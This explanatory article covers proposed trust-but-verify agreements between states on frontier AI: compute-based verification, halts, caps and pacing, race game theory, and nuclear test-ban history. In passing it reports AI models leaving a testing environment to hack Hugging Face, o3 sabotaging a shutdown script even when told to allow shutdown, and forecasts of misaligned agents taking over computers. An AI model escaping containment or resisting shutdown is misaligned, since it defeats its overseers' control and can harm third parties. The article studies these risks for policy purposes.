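# Trust-but-verify agreements between states on advanced AI: limits on risk, checks on compliance and the danger of losing control

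## What would a trust-but-verify agreement on AI be?

A trust-but-verify agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would let two or more states continue risky work on frontier AI up to an agreed limit, provided that each declares what it is doing and lets the others verify that it is keeping the agreement. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. States have made such agreements on nuclear tests and warheads, but as of December 2026 they have none on AI. According to the US government, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

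The idea appeals mainly to people who think that frontier AI is dangerous and that no country will slow down alone. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a workable pact would consist of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and that the two countries could keep it without trusting each other.

### The proverb and the missile treaty

The name comes from a rhyming Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*. Suzanne Massie, a historian of Russia whom Ronald Reagan invited to the White House in 1984, taught it to him, according to The World's *Trust, but verify* (2014). Reagan used it often. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting," when Reagan said it at the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987.

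The treaty abolished a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. In *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Reagan (1987) said it would remove over 1,500 deployed Soviet warheads and some 400 American ones, and he pointed out that each country's inspection teams would live on the other's territory. The treaty expired in August 2019, when the National Security Archive (2019) republished its negotiating documents.

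The treaty that made the proverb famous was therefore a ban, which is in one respect easier to police than a limit. Once all the banned missiles are gone, finding even one proves a violation. Under a limit, finding a missile proves little until inspectors have counted the rest. Most proposals for AI would set limits, because governments and companies want to keep using the technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* borrows Reagan's phrase to argue that, with the right technical tools, the two countries could both slow down without "naively" trusting one another. Amodo promotes such tools, which is a reason to discount its optimism about them somewhat.

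### How developers build frontier AI, and what outsiders can see of it

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They feed the model enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and takes weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs that developers want and penalising the rest. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

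All of this takes compute, which means both the amount of calculation and the chips that perform it. Calculation is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, which for frontier models is a 1 followed by 25 or more zeros.

Compute is the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily observe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons. First, frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips sit in large buildings. Third, governments can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Fourth, inspectors can measure the chips. Fifth, few companies are involved, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's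 most advanced AI chips.

Software has none of these properties. A finished model is a file, and a copy of it looks like any other file. Inspectors who opened the file could not tell whether the model is dangerous, because in the board's judgement the methods for understanding a model's inner workings are still inadequate for proving anything about it to another party. States that want to limit danger will therefore probably have to count something observable that correlates with it.

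In its *Summary* of its research on verification, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that favours halting frontier AI development, calls training compute a useful but imperfect stand-in for what a model can do. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so counting chips does not show what their owner is using them for. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more compute when they are used, and less from larger pre-training runs. Developers have also learned to spread one training run over several data centres. Chips can still be detected, but an agreement that covered only the largest data centres would push anyone who wanted to cheat towards smaller ones.

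### Loss of control

Such an agreement would chiefly address the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and cannot reliably be stopped or corrected. A system can act against those intentions in quite ordinary ways. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under the training conditions. Specialists call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts in this way with what people want from it.

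A misaligned agent in a video game is harmless. According to the report's contributors, serious harm requires three conditions. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight or carrying out long plans; it must tend to use them that way; and people must have given it enough access to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

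The contributors judged that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI models belonging to the American company OpenAI left a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets online. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, accepts that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage.

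How strongly the incident supports worries about loss of control depends on how that term is defined, and definitions differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, sorted scenarios into three degrees by their severity and how hard they would be to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. On this scale, the Hugging Face attack was a deviation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries about bounded loss of control. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions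 of dollars in damage. This is one well-placed person's forecast. The incident demonstrated the misalignment, but the greater abilities are an extrapolation.

How an agreement defines loss of control would affect when its limits tighten. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 includes cases where an AI system "deviates from rules" its operators have set. Limits based on that definition might tighten every week, while limits that tightened only once nobody had a clear way to regain control would come too late to be useful.

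Borders offer little protection against any of this. An AI system that can break into one company's computers over a network can try the same on computers abroad, and a system that managed to copy itself could run wherever there were suitable chips. A government can regulate companies on its own soil, but foreign companies also create risks for its citizens. The Toda Peace Institute concludes that governance of risks on this scale must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. China has as much reason to care about safety practices in California as the United States has to care about those in Beijing.

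### Halts, caps, pacing and conditional agreements

Proposals for limiting frontier AI fall into four broad kinds, which ask for different sacrifices.

An agreement could halt the advance of AI altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, have drafted one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. Because the parties do not trust each other, the draft relies heavily on verification.

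A fixed cap permits everything below a stated line, such as a maximum number of FLOP for any one training run. It is the simplest limit to write down, but it loosens over time even if the number stays the same. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a run of a size that was harmless one year may produce a dangerous model a few years later. A cap set low enough is also a halt, because it stops progress at the frontier, at least for a while.

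Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. Amodei stresses that model training and technical progress would continue, but that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. They conceded in their letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools".

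*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, gives the clearest picture of what pacing might look like in numbers. One of its options would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The proposal is for American companies, though the group regards it as promising for an international deal too. No one knows how much time pacing could add. In the group's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

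A conditional agreement leaves development fairly free until risk rises, then tightens. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* proposes a coordinated slowdown, triggered by agreed risk thresholds and limited to the most capable systems, with verification among the few actors able to build them. *Coordinated Pausing* earlier proposed schemes for companies, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work if a model failed. Stopping would be voluntary at first and, in the strictest version, required by law. The AI Futures Project has suggested that a government require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a set limit, such as 1% a month, and adjust that limit according to what China does.

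In principle, the conditional agreement is the most attractive of the four because it requires little if the danger turns out to be small. It is also the hardest to run. The people in charge must agree on how to measure risk, notice in time that it has risen, and then act against the wishes of companies and ministries that want to carry on. The AI Futures Project thinks a risk threshold is the best regime if a government runs it well, but admits that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves the regime open to bad faith and incompetence. A cap set in FLOP is cruder, but it gives even hostile governments the same number to work from.

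### The five parts of an agreement

Whichever kind of agreement states choose, it needs a limit, declarations, checks, a way to judge compliance, and a response to violations. An imaginary agreement between two countries, A and B, shows how these parts depend on one another. Its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose the limit is that no training run may exceed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Each country owns one million advanced chips, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the time that a given number of chips needs to reach the limit is:

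days to reach the limit = 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400)

For the full million chips, this comes to about 29 days. Without monitoring, either country could break the agreement within a month of deciding to.

Each state therefore makes declarations. State A lists its data centres, the number of chips in each and their workload (the job the chips are doing), and gives notice before it starts any run above a tenth of the limit. The UN board describes a similar scheme, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and firms that rent out compute would confirm the notice before granting access. Declarations give inspectors specific claims to check, and they make concealment itself a breach, whatever the hidden chips are doing.

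B needs to check that A's list of sites is both accurate and complete. To check its accuracy, B's inspectors visit the listed sites to see whether the chips are there and are doing what A says. These visits cannot reveal a covert site, a data centre that A has left off the list, so B relies on satellites, intelligence and records of chip sales to find those. MIRI's researchers think that inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips almost immediately with existing technology. Establishing what the chips are calculating is much harder, particularly if A wants to keep its models secret from B.

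Suppose that B's inspectors find 990,000 chips where A declared a million. The 10,000 missing chips may have broken down, or a clerk may have counted them twice. If A has hidden them, they would need almost eight years to reach the limit on their own. Had the inspectors found only 700,000 chips, the missing 300,000 could reach it in 96 days. Both cases are false declarations on paper, but a joint commission that takes six months to reach a finding would be adequate for the first and too slow for the second. If A can veto the finding, B will end up deciding alone. The agreement therefore has to settle in advance who decides, on what evidence and by what date.

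B's response has to be proportionate to what it finds. For 10,000 chips, B might demand an explanation and a second inspection. For 300,000, it might suspend its own obligations at once, and A should know in advance that it would. If ending the agreement is the only penalty, B will hesitate to impose it over a few thousand chips, and A can predict this and cheat in small steps.

The limit can change while the other parts of the agreement stay in place. If A and B wanted a halt, they would forbid any run that could advance the frontier. To pace development, they might let the cap rise by a fixed percentage every year. A conditional version could keep the cap at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and cut it to a tenth of that after a serious incident in either country. This version would need additional checks, because B would have to learn of incidents inside A's companies, which counting chips would not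 reveal. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the difficulty. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that the models were its own.

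## Is slowing down a form of unilateral disarmament?

Opponents of limits on AI often object that slowing down would be unilateral disarmament. A country that scraps its weapons while its enemy keeps them becomes weaker and makes nobody safer, and they expect the same of a country that holds back its AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The most advanced AI will give the country that has it decisive economic and military power.
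2. Rival countries, above all China, will not stop developing it.
3. A country that loses the lead will not regain it.
4. A country that holds back therefore hands decisive power to its rival.

The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that the winning country will be able to control what it has built.

### Who makes the argument

American officials have made versions of this argument since early 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, many Trump officials thought at the time that people were dramatically overstating the dangers. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports that David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", gave that warning in January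 2026. In June, the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He answered that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Two days later, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Both articles appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but they relay these remarks from Reuters.

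According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke out against slowing down that same month, while the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind came out in favour. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Some commentators agreed with Huang, and the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up their view.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, security analysts Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest case that slowing down is a form of unilateral disarmament. They argue that no country can be a great power without its own cutting-edge AI, and that American and Chinese aims for the world order are incompatible. In their view, China favours arms control partly because it is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows while it speeds up.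 They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and to develop its own AI as quickly as possible.

Advocates of a slowdown accept part of the disarmament argument. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, and conceded that Chinese labs' models were not far behind in intelligence. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning that even if Chinese developers kept control of their AI, China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

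### When racing pays

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. Whether this fits depends on how dangerous the race is, as some invented numbers for countries A and B illustrate.

Suppose that leading alone is worth 100 to a country and falling behind is worth 20. If both countries hold back or both race, neither leads. Each gets 60 if both hold back, but 50 if both race, because they spend money and lose goodwill by racing. A loss of control that ruins both countries is worth 0. The first number in each cell is A's expected value and the second is B's.

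| What the countries do | No risk of losing control | 50% risk if one races, 60% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| A races, B holds back | 100, 20 | 50, 10 |
| A holds back, B races | 20, 100 | 10, 50 |
| Both race | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |

If there is no risk of losing control, A should race whatever B does. Racing gives A 100 rather than 60 if B holds back, and 50 rather than 20 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the disarmament argument is sound in this case.

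With the high risk, A no longer wants to race if B holds back, because it would give up a certain 60 for an expected 50. If B races, A still does better to race too, because racing gives it 20 and holding back gives it 10. Each country now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes, in which both countries hold back or both race. Countries with the same view of the danger can end up in either one, depending on what they expect each other to do.

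If B holds back, A gains by racing only when 100 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 60, where *p* is the probability that a lone race ends in disaster. That requires *p* to be below 40%. If B is already racing, the level of danger matters less than how much A would add to it. In the example, B's race alone carries a 50% risk, so staying out is worth 10 to A. Joining is worth 50 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is now the risk with both racing, and this falls below 10 only if A's entry pushes the risk above 80%. The danger of a race therefore gives A a strong reason to want an agreement but a much weaker reason to stop alone.

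These results depend heavily on the value of a lead, which Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates. To field drones, a country whose model scores well on benchmarks still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the military units, and China may be ahead in some of those while America has the better model. If leading alone were worth only 70, racing against a restrained rival would no longer be the better choice once the risk passed about 14%.

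A country that loses its lead in AI may not lose it permanently. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges the idea that, because transformative AI is two years away, those two years alone will decide the contest. But if AI can improve its own successors, even a short lead might grow quickly, and past technologies would be a poor guide to how easily the loser could catch up.

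The unstated assumption that AI will stay under control looks even weaker. Bauschard points out that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when discussing China. Dodge and Hochberg are similarly inconsistent. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. (According to their note, the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) They conclude that AI is developing something like a mind of its own, then recommend building it as fast as possible. The tests were contrived and do not show that a rushed AI would escape, but they make it odd to treat that risk as zero.

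Racing could also cause the conflict it is meant to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's case for pacing

Many people who build frontier AI think they are caught in such a game. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of frontier AI companies, eventually drew 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The signatories write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they request tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their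 successors.

According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the letter's wording. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it from their official accounts. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, observes that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to. They want to prevent the enormously faster progress that they expect from automated research.

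IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's reasoning in August 2026. It found empirical support, though with much uncertainty, for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is the right response rested more on qualitative argument.

In a longer argument in September, Amodei said that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided that companies spent it on safety. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

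He proposes that outside evaluators work within each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Each company could begin bringing in evaluators on its own, but some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) nevertheless calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that developers can make it safely. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is hard to reconcile with "undesirable", but it suggests that he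 chiefly objects to pausing alone.

### How much of its lead can a country spend?

According to Bauschard, Amodei responds to the charge of disarmament by arguing that democracies can slow down by up to the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones. If they slow down by more, he argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a similar rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 mathematical model. Each team has a capability score and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it finishes first. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the loser considers a rival's victory as bad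 as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's scores, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can overtake only by being less cautious than *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's caution, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can afford caution up to the point where these are equal:

*s* − Δ = *s* × (1 − *e*), and therefore *s* = Δ ÷ *e*

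With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 60% with the same lead. A leader can therefore raise this chance by getting further ahead or by making its rival less afraid of losing.

In the model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is close behind has good reason to cut corners. Inspections that revealed how close a race was, without limiting it, might therefore increase the danger. However, the model does not include binding agreements, so it cannot show what effect inspections would have as part of one.

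Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much the American lead would allow the United States to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other means of holding China back. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If that is right, the United States could use up its whole lead and still not be safe, and it would need an agreement with China to get the rest of the time.

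IFP would lengthen the lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and by protecting model weights from theft. But these measures may also raise enmity, and in the model, doubling both the lead (Δ) and enmity (*e*) leaves the leader no safer. Experts quoted by Qi see American calls for a slowdown and for speed as two ways of containing China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place.

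Some precautions would not use up any of the lead. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues for working with China on AI safety without trusting it, sharing frontier models with it or slowing down. IFP looked for measures that would be worth having even if the danger proved small and would not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Its suggestions include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, research into verification, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The disarmament argument has little force against any of these because they do not slow development, but for the same reason they would not give Amodei his extra year or two.

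### What companies did alone in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for leading developers to be able to slow or pause together, but said that one company pausing alone would accomplish much less, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic thought a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Five days after the call, it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

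OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer because of an accident. According to Axios, Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause model training. Mittal, in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, describes a two-week pause in model testing and a slowdown in frontier development. He opposes a national pause, which he thinks would help China at America's expense.

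Anthropic went further in November when it put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project ran these steps through its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though the group suspects the true figure is slightly higher. If the 14-day wait stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would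 delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that during the wait, researchers use the previous model, which is nearly as good.

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. Still, the model would have to be wrong by a large factor for these steps to delay dangerous AI by even one year. The figures also weaken the charge of disarmament, since a step that causes a three-day delay cannot give China much of an advantage. Investors do not seem to have seen the step as a sacrifice either, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news.

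For those who want a full stop, the slowdown on offer is too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after seeing the 14-day offer.

Lifland argues for a much larger unilateral step. He wants a US pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined effort to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. The pause would have a time limit and would use up some of the US lead. That sacrifice would make it a better signal than Anthropic's delay. However, China might prolong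 the talks while using the pause to catch up, so the United States would have to decide beforehand how long to wait.

### Who should set the pace?

Several critics think companies should not be making these decisions at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but observes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. Karpf expects an industry that shapes its own rules to drop them when they become inconvenient. The Fudan University analysis notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June, three days before it called for a pause. It also reports Sacks's accusation that the company stokes fear to get regulation that would hurt cheaper open-source rivals. OpenAI argued in the same week that elected governments should set the pace of AI development, not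 any one company or interest group.

This shows why a company's promise is a poor foundation for an agreement between states. A company can withdraw a voluntary delay whenever a competitor gets ahead, and China has no reason to treat the delay as an American commitment. Amodei could still be right about the danger, and his November essay does ask for legislation. Leaving matters as they are does not remove the problem. Johnson, who opposes a moratorium, says that AI companies can regulate themselves, but they would then still control the pace.

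### Would a deal bind only the honest side?

The simplest reply to the disarmament argument is that a limit both countries keep is not unilateral. This reply depends on verification. Suppose A secretly starts to race, but B finds out early enough to join in before A has won. A then gets at most 50, the payoff when both race, instead of the 100 it would get from racing alone. That is less than the 60 it had while both held back. This is true even when there is no risk of losing control, so an agreement can work without the two governments sharing the same fears about AI, provided that B notices in time and is willing to act.

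Dodge and Hochberg expect an AI treaty between the United States and China to fail. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. The treaty would therefore restrain the United States while giving China information. They doubt that inspectors could correct this, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change in anyone's inventory. They consider computing time, model weights and engineering talent all unsuited to inspections or caps.

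Their points about weights and talent are sound, but their doubts about computing fit badly with their own recommendation to keep advanced chips out of China. They admit that chips get past those controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If smuggling on that scale would ruin a limit on chips, it would also seriously weaken export controls. A limit would require inspections inside China, which export controls mostly do not, but both depend on knowing where the chips are.

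Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples raise a different difficulty. Germany broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. By their account, the other parties knew but did nothing because they lacked the political will, so better inspectors would not have helped.

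## What do earlier arms-control limits teach?

The victors of the First World War imposed limits on Germany, but since the 1970s states have also negotiated them. Three of the resulting agreements resemble most proposals for AI because they allow a dangerous activity up to a numerical limit. The limits were 150 kilotons for a nuclear test, 3.67% enrichment for Iranian uranium, and 1,550 deployed warheads each for the United States and Russia. A long dispute over measurement nearly ruined the first agreement, the United States withdrew from the second, and the third expired. Secret cheating on the limits did not end any of the three.

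### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the United States and the Soviet Union tested their weapons underground. The largest explosions sometimes released radioactive material that drifted across borders. Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet diplomat at the talks that led the two countries to limit these explosions, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that both sides had practically finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. He writes that they had much less need for very large tests by then, so the limit would do little to restrict their weapons programs.

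The delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the limit on explosive yield blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The diplomats dropped the idea, partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow was willing to accept.

A former deputy of Henry Kissinger told Timerbaev how the final number was chosen. The American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this was too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, but then had President Nixon ask for 150 in Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev accepted. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen. In this account, nobody asks how precisely seismologists could distinguish 150 kilotons from 200.

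Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974, and the limit was to apply from the end of March 1976. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons, so under the limit each country could still test weapons more than eleven times as powerful.

The treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals and storing gas, because the Soviet Union had a growing programme of them. From outside, such an explosion looks the same as a weapons test. After a year and a half of talks, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 closed this gap by setting the same limit of 150 kilotons for a single explosion. It also let observers from the other side attend large group explosions, though they could not examine the devices.

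### How to measure an explosion from another continent

American seismologists could not visit the Soviet test sites, so they estimated the yield of each explosion (the energy it released) from the waves it sent through the Earth. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains the method. Stations thousands of kilometres away record the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the planet's interior. Seismologists measure its amplitude, *A*, in nanometres and its period, *T*, in seconds, and calculate a magnitude:

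*m*<sub>b</sub> = log(*A* ÷ *T*) + *B*

Here *B* corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. To turn the magnitude into a yield, seismologists use a formula that they have fitted to explosions of known size. The US government kept its own constants secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published ones for the two main test sites. With the yield, *Y*, in kilotons and logarithms to base 10, they are:

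Nevada: *m*<sub>b</sub> = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: *m*<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08. Putting 6.08 into the Nevada formula would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the legal limit.

The difference comes from the rock. Beneath Nevada it is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Beneath the Soviet site it is old, cold and solid, and it transmits the wave strongly. American seismologists had derived their formula from explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, so they had to subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before using it. The size of that correction largely determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating, as the published constants show:

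| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 170 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

### Was the Soviet Union cheating?

After 1976, the largest Soviet tests rose from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2. In Nevada, a test of magnitude 6.2 would have had a yield of 600 to 700 kilotons. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty.

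In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blame the accusation on a bad correction. Defense Department researchers had demonstrated the difference between the sites in the early 1970s. The government accepted no correction until 1977 and then chose 0.2 without explaining why, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. Evernden had done some of the early research and was defending his own results. But the Office of Technology Assessment also put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 and reported that panels of seismologists had repeatedly told the government to subtract more.

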